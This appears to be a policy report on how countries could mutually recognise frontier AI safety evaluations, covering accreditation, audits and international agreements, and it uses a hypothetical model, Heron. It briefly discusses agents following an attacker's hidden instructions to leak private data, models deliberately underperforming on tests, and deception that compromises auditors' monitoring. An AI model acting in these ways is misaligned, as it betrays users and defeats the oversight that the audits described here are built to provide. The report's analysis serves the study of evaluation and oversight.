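Some models that looked safe may only have been less capable. On the tasks about private information, one model's pass rate was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team who graded Farsi suspected that the model was worse at following an attacker's hidden instructions in Farsi, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. A certificate based on that score might therefore not hold for a later version with better Farsi.

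In a separate part of the exercise, the UK, the EU and Australia tested two other models on hacking puzzles, changing one condition at a time. Rewording the instructions, removing one tool or doubling the amount of text a model could process on each attempt had no significant effect. This suggests that institutes needn't match every detail, but the result may not last. Both models failed the hard puzzles most of the time, and Seah and colleagues warn that a tight limit on text could hide a stronger model's abilities. Changing the temperature did affect one of the two models. The report's detailed results identify it as Model E but its summary identifies it as Model F, so a laboratory that relied on the summary would adjust the wrong model.

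Repeated attempts mattered more. On the easier of the two sets, one model solved 45 of the 79 puzzles on some attempts and failed them on others, so an institute that ran each puzzle once could easily get a different score the next day. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and changed little after that.

The most informative exercise for mutual recognition is a smaller one, in which institutes in Singapore and South Korea ran the same tasks on test systems they had built separately. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes the 12 office tasks, such as handling a refund, that could lead an agent to reveal private data. Each institute wrote six. Both tested the same three models ten times on every task, using the same criteria and the same judge model.

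They got different answers. The table shows correctness results for the six Korean tasks. The column that counts stopped runs as failures was recalculated from the published counts.

| Model | Criteria met: Singapore | Criteria met: Korea | Fully correct runs: Singapore | Singapore, with stopped runs as failures | Fully correct runs: Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86.4% | 90.2% | 71.4% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
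| B | 93.5% | 84.5% | 74.5% | 68.3% | 66.7% |
| C | 89.7% | 74.2% | 65.4% | 56.7% | 50.0% |

Model C met the second-highest share of criteria in the Singapore institute's report and the lowest share in the Korean institute's. A buyer choosing between Models A and C would have picked differently depending on which report they read.

Baek and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but differences in how the institutes handled unfinished runs probably contributed. Singapore stopped agents after 60 steps and left those runs out of its percentages, which removed 17 of its 180 runs on the Korean tasks. Korea used a different kind of limit and had no stopped runs. If Singapore had counted its stopped runs as failures, the gap for Model C in fully correct runs would have shrunk by more than half, from about 15 points to 7.

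Unfinished runs do not explain all the differences between the institutes' results. On Singapore's own tasks, where neither institute had any unfinished runs, Model B was fully correct and safe in 58.3 per cent of Singapore's runs and 35.0 per cent of Korea's. With 60 runs each, that gap is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance, although it was the largest of six such gaps. In Singapore the agent and a simulated user took turns to speak, while in Korea the agent had to decide to ask the user a question. Some of the tools also differed. The institutes kept such differences on purpose, to see the same problem under different conditions, so they could probably get closer results if they tried.

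Scoring went much better. The judge agreed with human graders on 99.3 per cent of criteria in the Singapore sample and 95.6 per cent in the Korean one. The tasks differed from those in the earlier exercise, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the wording of the criteria probably helped. The institutes had broken each task into factual yes-or-no questions, such as whether any email disclosed an API key (a kind of password for software), instead of asking whether the agent had leaked "sensitive information". Together, the exercises suggest that institutes can standardise scoring fairly well with careful criteria, and that how they set up an agent's tools, user and limits is now the bigger obstacle.

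### Questions the members left open

The February 2026 consensus came with five open questions, and by July members had published answers to some of them.

One question was how to test a whole AI system rather than only the model inside it. A bank may give Heron access to customer records, email and a set of internal rules, and each of these can change what Heron does. Singapore's institute recommends starting from the risks of the particular system, building a realistic environment, and checking both the result and how the system reached it. This should produce more useful tests, but it makes results harder to transfer, because a finding about one bank's system is weak evidence about another's. The exercise with Korea shows how much the surrounding software can matter even when the model is the same.

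France's institute advises evaluators with limited time and money to first ask which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. They can then start with light tests and go deeper only if those reveal something. This is a sensible way to spend a small budget, but when the test is for a dangerous ability, a poorer institute may stop where a richer one would have continued and found the problem. NAAIMES has not settled whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

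Members also asked whether every evaluation needs a risk model, meaning an explanation of how the measured ability could lead to harm. Some evaluators use one, but a test on a public benchmark may not measure a risk. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada considers report templates useful but warns that too rigid a format could encourage gaming.

### Publishing a test or keeping it secret

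The last issue, what evaluators should disclose, is probably the hardest for a common standard. France needs the questions from Canada's test to repeat it. But if Canada publishes them, Heron's developer can train on them, either deliberately or by collecting them with other web data. A high score may then show only that Heron was trained on the answers.

Canada's institute recommends that evaluators be open by default and publish their purpose, method, model version, settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest. They should hold back dangerous content, techniques for defeating safeguards and at least part of the question set. How much they disclose also depends on the reader. The public might get a description of the questions and some invented examples, a trusted government institute might get the questions themselves, and the developer might need full details of a weakness to fix it.

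Keeping some questions secret also helps evaluators detect training on the published ones. If Heron scores 85 per cent on the public half of a test and 65 per cent on an equally hard secret half, it was probably trained on the public half or something close to it. A small reserve of secret questions would not solve the problem, though, because developers can use the published questions to generate thousands of similar ones for training. The Canadian institute therefore concludes that only withholding a large proportion of the questions substantially reduces the risk, but evaluators still disagree about how large that proportion should be.

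In the joint exercise on languages, by contrast, the organisers put the datasets in a public repository, so anyone can now run the same prompts on Heron. Because the prompts are public, a good result on them today would be much weaker evidence than it was for the original two models.

Outside scientists cannot check secret test questions for mistakes, and a developer who fails a secret test has little means of challenging the result. NAAIMES members could share their secret questions, which would let France check Canada's work, for example, but a country outside the network would still have to take the result on trust.

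A common standard could avoid part of the conflict by publishing the method and a few sample questions, while institutes write new questions for each round and release the old ones afterwards. The institutes would have to show that the new set was as hard as the old one, perhaps by including some of the same secret questions in both. Even those questions would not stay secret indefinitely, because the developer receives every question when an institute tests Heron on the developer's servers. The institute therefore needs either a binding promise that the developer will not keep the questions or a copy of the model to run itself.

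## How governments could commit to a common standard

A shared test method becomes an obligation only if governments commit to it. Without that commitment, Heron's developer could decline to take a biological-weapons test, and any government could ignore the result, even if the NAAIMES institutes had agreed on every detail of the test. So far, governments have signed voluntary declarations and bilateral agreements. Some researchers also want them to restrict trade with countries that regulate AI too weakly. These approaches differ in which countries are likely to join, what would make members comply, and what a country loses by staying out.

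### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. They agreed on the Paris Declaration, which press reports often call the Paris Call, after the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), governments, researchers and developers promise to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards. The declaration focuses on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of human control. Signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository, which could hold red-teaming protocols and stress-test results.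 A French official could then look up Canada's results for Heron and compare them with France's. The Government of the Netherlands has published the full text with a list of signatories.

Other promises are easier to escape. Under one, developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". If Heron's developer already hires a laboratory of its own choice, it could reasonably claim to be doing this. Signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This wording is much firmer, but each country chooses the standards, and developers in a country without any have nothing to comply with.

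The declaration has no deadlines or penalties, and it doesn't name anyone to check whether signatories keep their promises.

According to the Dutch government, nine countries and nine companies signed the declaration. The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Early press lists differed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries, without Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, and ten companies, including the Japanese firm Sakana AI. The three missing countries took part in the meeting and may have signed after the first lists came out, since the declaration was open to new signatories. It is unclear why Sakana AI is absent from the Dutch list.

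The missing signatories matter more than the discrepancy. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but the US did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Only four of the ten NAAIMES members are listed as signatories. Three large American companies did sign, although their government did not. A treaty could not have included them without their government, which is probably the best argument for a voluntary text.

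Critics doubt that the signatories will keep their promises. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the content but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The French safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacked a means of enforcement, and Stanciuc pointed out that it sets no shared limits on risk. CeSIA wanted such limits, and in September it had helped to write AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help to build more capable ones.

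The criticism is fair, but some of the promises are easy to check. In a year, anyone will be able to see whether the repository exists and includes the signatories' latest models. It will be harder to tell what they have left out, because the text doesn't define "non-sensitive". A developer could publish Heron's good results and withhold the bad ones as too dangerous to release.

Some signatories may not see the declaration as a step towards a single rule. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The UK wants to advance international standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

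### Agreements between two countries

Two governments that trust each other can go into more detail than a large group can. The UK and Canada announced a partnership on AI security in May 2024 and renewed it in October 2026. According to their joint statement, published by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, they plan to develop interoperable standards, which work together even if they are not identical, and to identify priorities for common international standards. They will also share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the US, Australia and New Zealand, and hold regular exchanges on evaluation methods.

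Most of this is still a plan. The two governments are only "exploring" coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges, and the statement does not oblige Canada to accept a British test of Heron. But it does address recognition of each other's practices, which two experienced institutes could try on a small scale before a larger group attempts it. Countries outside the partnership lose very little, so the agreement gives them little reason to raise their standards.

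The talks between the US and China would matter much more if they succeeded, because the two countries lead the world in AI. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also agreed to hold regular talks on AI, with the next in November.

Before that second meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Such an exchange would help American officials understand a Chinese test result, but it would not commit either country to run a test, publish the result or accept the other's results.

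Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. China reported a promise of greater cooperation on AI. But its foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism that the leaders had agreed on, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent highlighted an agreement on weapons, described in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) as a shared view that AI should not launch major military action without human involvement. Neither government had explained how this would work by 28 November, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

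But shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, VOA (2026) cited a Reuters report that the incident mechanism was not yet working and that senior officials were mostly contacting each other directly. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, told the news agency AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The talks may reduce the risk of misunderstanding between the two countries, but they have not yet produced anything Heron's buyers could use.

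### Certifying countries instead of companies

A country can stay out of voluntary promises and bilateral talks with almost no penalty. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes to change this through trade. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards for how countries oversee AI and certify the countries that meet them. Members could then refuse to import goods that rely on AI from uncertified countries, or to export specialised chips to those countries.

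The organisation's inspectors would assess Heron's home country instead of testing Heron. They would check whether the country has suitable laws and a regulator with enough skilled staff, and whether the regulator has the power to stop a release and uses it. If the inspectors were satisfied, Canada, France and Japan could import Heron without repeating all of the regulator's work. The scheme covers only civilian AI, not systems that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence services.

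Governments would have a commercial reason to commit to a common standard. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, expect uncertified countries to lose valuable trade relationships. Suppose an uncertified country's AI companies make profits of $10 billion a year abroad, and meeting the standard would cost them $1 billion a year. Being shut out of member countries would cost the companies more than complying if those countries accounted for more than a tenth of their foreign profits. Below that share, the companies would do better if their country stayed out.

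The ban also hurts the members, because they have to give up Heron. Each member would therefore like the others to enforce the ban while it keeps buying. In a stronger version of the proposal, a country has to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified, which makes free-riding harder. The WTO might not allow such restrictions, so Trager and colleagues' scheme would probably need careful legal design.

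Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that an international agency certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and that only certified countries be allowed to import the most advanced chips. Chips are physical objects that customs officers can stop, and very few companies can make them. Belfield estimates that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls each have six to 59 manufacturers.

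This threat works only on countries that need to import chips. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy, as it tried to build its own chip industry, though he thought it was many years behind. Companies can also rent computing power abroad, so an agency would have to monitor data centres as well as borders. Belfield also assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous computing power. If developers find ways to train dangerous models with much less, the proposal would be much less effective.

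### Lessons from aviation, shipping and banking

Trager and colleagues borrow from three organisations: the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Maritime Organization (IMO) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which combats money laundering. All three assess how well countries supervise their own companies.

| Organisation | Who checks a country | What a country with weak oversight may face |
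|---|---|---|
| ICAO | ICAO auditors examine its aviation authority | Other countries refuse new routes to its airlines |
| IMO | IMO auditors examine its maritime administration, and foreign ports inspect its ships | Ports inspect its ships more often and detain unsafe ones |
| FATF | Experts from other countries assess its laws and how well it applies them | FATF puts it on a public list, and foreign banks treat its customers with more suspicion |

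In each case, most of the pressure comes from other countries or from businesses, not from the organisation itself. ICAO cannot ground an airline, but after its auditors found serious problems with Thailand's aviation authority in 2015, the US lowered Thailand's safety rating. Thai airlines could not start new services to the US until the US restored the rating in 2025. FATF has no treaty behind it, yet more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its recommendations, largely because their banks need to do business with banks in FATF member countries.

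The comparison with aviation is weakest for border enforcement. A country can refuse to let a Thai airliner land, but Heron's answers are harder to block because they arrive over the internet, possibly inside another company's product. It would be harder still to find out whether a foreign manufacturer had used an uncertified model to design a car. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them, and trade restrictions can't get them back. The Paris signatories acknowledged the danger of people removing the safeguards from such models, but did not agree on a response.

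Aviation authorities also know much more about what makes an aircraft safe than AI regulators know about what makes an AI system safe. They have decades of accident investigations and can measure how much stress a wing will bear. AI tests cannot yet rule out a dangerous ability, so an international auditor would struggle to tell a good AI regulator from one that merely keeps tidy records.

Shipping is a warning as well as a model, because owners can register a ship in a country they have little connection with, and some choose one with lenient supervision. Port inspections exist partly to catch what those countries miss. They apply to all foreign ships, including those from countries outside the relevant treaty, so staying out brings no advantage. AI has no real equivalent. A customer's government can send Heron questions, but it usually cannot examine the model without the developer's help.

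FATF can press a small financial centre very hard because its members include the countries with the largest banks. An AI organisation without the US and China would be in a weak position, because its members would be threatening to cut themselves off from many of the best models. FATF's experience also shows why inspectors have to look beyond legislation. It used to concentrate on whether a country had the right laws, but since 2013 it has also assessed whether those laws achieve results.

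### The case against a binding rule

The US government rejects the idea. At APEC, Trump said that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI (News, *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). Xi instead called for coordination to keep AI under human control. Part of Trump's argument is that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). This objection is serious because a slow approval process could delay a model that finds new medicines as well as one that helps terrorists.

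Trump's position leaves some room for common methods. He also said the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. The US belongs to NAAIMES, and days before the summit it signed a declaration with nine partners on protecting AI supply chains. It seems to object more to outside control than to cooperation. Other governments could also regulate American models without American consent. The EU's AI Act already applies to foreign developers that sell in the EU, and the governments of a group of large markets could adopt the same test as a condition of sale. But the US could retaliate, which smaller countries would have good reason to fear.

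Governments could also agree on a weak rule and then be stuck with it. A text that dozens of countries can accept will probably require little, and a treaty can stop countries from demanding more. Under ICAO's founding treaty, for example, a country has to recognise another's airworthiness certificates if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. If an AI treaty had a similar clause, France might have to admit Heron on the strength of a Canadian test that French experts considered too easy. On a related point, Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, which signed the Paris Declaration, told CEPA, a policy research centre, that rigid regimes such as the AI Act struggle to keep up with the technology.

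Treaty writers have ways to deal with both problems. The IMO changes many of its technical rules by "tacit acceptance", under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough countries object. An AI treaty could contain the duty to test and leave the test itself to an annex that experts update in this way. It could also let countries demand more than the minimum. These devices help only if the members want a stronger rule, because a majority that prefers a lenient one could just as easily use the quicker procedure to weaken the rule.

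National security is a harder obstacle. To show that Heron is dangerous, an evaluator may have to work out exactly how to get an attack plan from it. The US would not want to share that method with China, or give foreign inspectors access to a model they might steal. The UK and Canada can share such material through the Five Eyes, but a worldwide organisation would have no comparable channel. Certifying countries avoids some of this difficulty because inspectors can examine the regulator's procedures without seeing the model, though this also gives them weaker evidence. Exempting military AI makes agreement easier too, but the exempt systems may be among the most dangerous, and a government could reclassify a civilian project as military to exempt it.

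Finally, governments have different values and very different laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the jurisdictions it covered addressed the same four functions in similar terms, but differed in nearly everything else, including which models to regulate. Of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, 15 use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea define it by a property of the model and add a numerical trigger. The EU's strictest duties apply from about 10²⁵ computing operations in training and South Korea's from 10²⁶, so Heron would cross only the EU threshold if its training took 5 × 10²⁵.

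Governments could agree on a binding rule without settling all of this. The Paris signatories want to concentrate on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and the risks that concern both the United States and China include hacking of infrastructure, bioweapons and AI agents that escape control. Governments could limit the rule to those risks, agree on which models to test, and promise to share the results, while each still decided for itself which models to allow. Critics of the Paris Declaration would find this too little, because a country could report an alarming result for Heron and still permit its sale, although its trading partners would have seen the result and could keep Heron out of their own markets.

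## How evaluators are accredited and certificates recognised abroad

French or Japanese officials need a reason to trust the Canadian laboratory that tested Heron before they act on its result. In most industries, accreditation provides that reason. An accreditation body checks the laboratory, and accreditation bodies from other countries check that body. This system already covers goods such as toys and electrical equipment, but most of it does not yet exist for frontier models.

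### Following one certificate

Suppose ISO and IEC had published a complete method, including a pass mark, for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons, and Heron's developer wanted a certificate from Canada. Four standards from the ISO/IEC 17000 family would apply to the organisations involved.

| Standard | Who has to meet it | What they would do for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | The Standards Council of Canada checks the laboratory and the certifiers |
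| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | A laboratory in Toronto tests version 2.1 |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | A certifier decides whether version 2.1 meets the standard |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | A certifier audits how the developer runs its AI work |

The Toronto laboratory applies to the Standards Council, whose assessors read its procedures, interview its staff and watch them run a test. The assessors want evidence that the laboratory is impartial and competent, and that the method works when the laboratory uses it. If they are satisfied, the Council accredits the laboratory for a scope, a list of particular kinds of test. A laboratory accredited to test children's car seats couldn't use that accreditation to vouch for a result on Heron.

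Accredited laboratories also have to compare their results with those of others where they can, usually through proficiency testing, in which an organiser gives several laboratories the same item. A common score is z = (x − X)/σ, where x is the laboratory's result, X is the reference value and σ is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. A z between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. Suppose the reference score for Heron is 66 per cent and σ is 4 points. A laboratory that reports 78 per cent has a z of 3, and by convention it has to find out what went wrong.

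If the laboratory says whether Heron passed, it also needs a decision rule, which sets how to treat uncertainty. Suppose a model passes if it answers no more than 65 per cent of the dangerous questions, and Heron answers 124 out of 200, or 62 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 55 to 69 per cent. Heron passes if only its score has to be within the limit, but fails if the whole interval does. ISO/IEC 17025 requires the laboratory to document its rule but doesn't impose a particular one, so a common standard would need to specify one.

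The certifier then reviews the report. Under ISO/IEC 17065, the person who makes the final decision cannot have taken part in the evaluation. The certificate covers version 2.1 only, and the developer must tell the certifier about changes that could affect the result. The scheme sets how much surveillance the certifier carries out. If the certifier suspends or withdraws the certificate, the developer must stop advertising it.

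Frequent updates make this arrangement harder to maintain. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, found that a more detailed certificate may have to expire sooner, particularly for software made of many changing parts. A certificate for one exact version of Heron could be out of date within weeks, while one that covers "Heron and its updates" would be much weaker evidence about any one version.

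Management systems change more slowly, so their certificates last longer. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the certifier audits the company in two stages, returns in each of the next two years, and does a full recertification audit in the third year.

### How accreditation crosses borders

A French official probably knows very little about the Standards Council of Canada, and peer evaluation is meant to make up for this. A team of assessors from other countries' accreditation bodies visits the Council, reads its files, and watches its staff assess laboratories. The Council has to correct any failings before the members of a mutual recognition arrangement decide whether to admit it. They repeat the evaluation at least every four years. Regional groups do much of this work. *International recognition*, from IAAC, the group for the Americas, explains that a regional group itself needs recognition from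 the global body.

Until recently there were two global bodies, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) for laboratories and inspection, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) for certifiers. They set up their recognition arrangements in 2000 and voted in 2019 to merge, according to *The Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, from the American accreditation body ANAB. The merged organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, began full operations on 1 January 2026. *Why Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated matters* (2026), from its Australian member NATA, reports that the new organisation has taken over all the functions of ILAC and IAF. According to IAF (2026), one arrangement will cover everything the two older ones did, and existing accreditations keep their recognition during the change.

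Accreditation bodies promise to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent to their own, a principle that UKAS, the British accreditation body, describes as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". But the promise doesn't bind governments. Under the WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments should accept foreign assessments "whenever possible", if they are satisfied that these give equivalent assurance, and should take accreditation into account as a sign of competence. A French regulator could therefore agree that the Toronto laboratory is excellent and still refuse its report.

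Accreditation cannot settle everything the regulator would have to accept. The Canadian test has to measure what French or EU law covers, and the law has to allow a foreign body to do the assessment. The EU and Canada have agreed to accept each other's assessment bodies for goods such as toys and machinery, but not for AI models. France also has to decide whether a score of 62 per cent is an acceptable risk, because an accreditation body has no authority to do so.

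### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Companies can already get accredited certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. It requires a company to adopt an AI policy, assess the risks and effects of its systems, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct its failings. An annex lists controls, and the company has to justify leaving any of them out. The certificate's scope may be limited to one division or product line.

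If Heron's developer has this certificate, a customer learns that an outside auditor found a working system for managing AI within that scope. But suppose Heron does badly on a test for dangerous biology, and the company's procedure allows a senior manager to release it anyway. If the manager follows the procedure and records the reasons, the company could keep its certificate. It could also release a new version of Heron the day after the audit without affecting the certificate.

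*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes an experiment that illustrates how much testing can add to a review of paperwork. The researchers rebuilt a system that recognises emotions in faces and assessed it against a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer that requires evidence about the system itself. Technical tests exposed weaknesses in the documentation, the testing procedures and the consistency of the system's performance, which the team then corrected. The exercise was limited because the team assessed its own system and covered only two of the catalogue's six dimensions, reliability and fairness.

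ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets extra requirements for the certifiers. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to management systems of every kind. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the audit team must know about AI and its risks, which should stop a certifier from sending someone who has only audited factories. The certifier must also allow enough time for the audit, based on factors such as the company's size and whether it develops AI or only uses it. The certifier still audits the company, and ISO/IEC 42006 does not require anyone to test Heron.

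### When the EU requires an outside assessor

The AI Act assigns some assessments to notified bodies, which are organisations that an EU country has designated. An organisation applying for designation can use accreditation as evidence of its competence, but accreditation does not replace designation. A Canadian laboratory could do this work only if Canada and the EU had an agreement that allowed it.

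Most high-risk systems don't need a notified body. A company that builds Heron into software for sorting job applicants can check the software against the Act's requirements itself, draw up a declaration and apply the CE mark. The same goes for systems that help to mark exams or decide who gets a loan.

The rules are stricter for biometric systems, which include the emotion recognition software that Autischer and colleagues studied. The provider can assess such a system itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or, where they exist, the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise it must use a notified body. The delay to the standards could therefore give notified bodies more work, but with less guidance on what to check. Autischer and colleagues warn that certifiers lack objective criteria without such standards.

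AI in a product already covered by EU safety rules, such as a lift, generally follows the assessment procedure for that product, which may involve a notified body. A notified body's certificate lasts up to five years for these products and up to four for the biometric systems. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented at the start do not count as substantial modifications.

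None of this applies to Heron when its developer sells it as a general-purpose model. The developer has to evaluate it for serious risks, and the European Commission can evaluate it too, but no notified body certifies it. A model that might help someone make a weapon therefore doesn't need the kind of certificate that a face-recognition system may need. The Commission supervises such models directly instead, which is defensible while there are so few frontier developers, but this produces no certificate for Canada or Japan to recognise.

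### American audit duties

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits start in 2028 and apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that fails to get an audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

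The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law, which includes following its own published framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor access to all reasonably necessary materials, although the developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. The auditor's report must describe any material deviations, the audit methods and the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

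The Act does not expressly require the auditor to test a model. If a developer commits in its framework to a weak test for biological weapons and runs it, the auditor could report full compliance. The framework must describe how the developer takes account of national and international standards, but the developer chooses its own risk thresholds.

Illinois does not require accreditation either. Auditors need "demonstrated competence" and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards". The second phrase comes from financial auditing, where professional bodies have written such standards, but no comparable set exists for frontier AI. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build the expertise.

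The Act lets Illinois designate a federal rule that requires equivalent audits and incident reports, and a developer can then comply with that rule instead. The Act has no similar provision for foreign audits, so even a very thorough Canadian audit would not replace the Illinois one.

In California, an early version of the bill SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits over injuries or damage. Another bill, AB 1405, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report auditors' misconduct. A register would let Heron's customers see who was auditing it, but registration is weaker than accreditation unless someone also examines the auditors' work.

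The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor, and review by a board committee.

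US officials and the companies that signed the AI accord met on 3 December to set dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the deadline for the standards they would presumably check. The announcement did not mention any qualifications the auditors must have.

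People in the auditing business have criticised this gap. The summary of an article by Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, includes the question "Who audits the AI auditors?" Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both have a commercial interest; Desai's firm, for example, sells accredited AI assurance. But the argument about undercutting is another case of Akerlof's lemons problem, since customers cannot tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

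### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make that difference visible. The levels describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. More confidence requires more access, time and money. The costs below are loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor gets | A claim it could support | What it could miss |
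|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of the model through an API, with filters on or off, plus a few internal documents | "We found no evidence that Heron can reliably help with new cyberattacks" | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | A partial view inside key systems, samples of logs, safety and incident records, and interviews with staff | "We reproduced the developer's tests, and it followed its release rules" | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs |
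| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, training data and computing records, and the right to examine any decision | "There were no undisclosed training runs above the agreed size" | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, inspection of hardware, surprise visits and several independent teams | "The developer kept to the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat" | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

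At AAL-1, the auditor sends Heron questions through an API, an interface for other software, and reads its answers. The auditor can also see the model's written reasoning and the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. For facts about the company, such as how it trained Heron, the auditor relies mostly on what the company reports. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some professions would not call this an audit.

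An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. For example, the developer might claim that Heron failed tests of virus engineering. The auditor would repeat some of those tests, look inside the model for signs that it was deliberately underperforming, and check that customers were getting the same model that was tested. The auditor would also read the records of the decision to release Heron and interview the people involved, which could reveal that managers had ignored a warning.

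At AAL-3, auditors can examine the whole company. They account for how the developer has used its computing power, because an unexplained gap might mean there is a secret model. Someone other than the developer has to pay them. At AAL-4, auditors assume that the developer may be trying hard to cheat, so they also test samples of the chips for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as checking whether the US and China are keeping to an agreement.

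They emphasise the whole company because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might find that the public version of Heron is well protected without knowing that the developer's staff use a stronger version with no filters. The developer might switch on a new tool after the audit. Or the public service might be secure while thieves can steal the weights from another server and run them without the service's filters.

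Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by early to mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with significant investment soon. When they wrote, only AAL-1 had been tried, in early pilots, so their claims about what audits at the higher levels could detect are predictions. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might benefit from more demand for audits.

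Customers could easily misread the levels, because a higher level means that the auditor is more certain, not that the model is safer. An AAL-3 auditor could conclude with great confidence that Heron is dangerous. Two audits at the same level may also not be comparable. AAL-1 auditors use private sets of tests, so Canada and France could each commission an AAL-1 audit of Heron and learn about different abilities.

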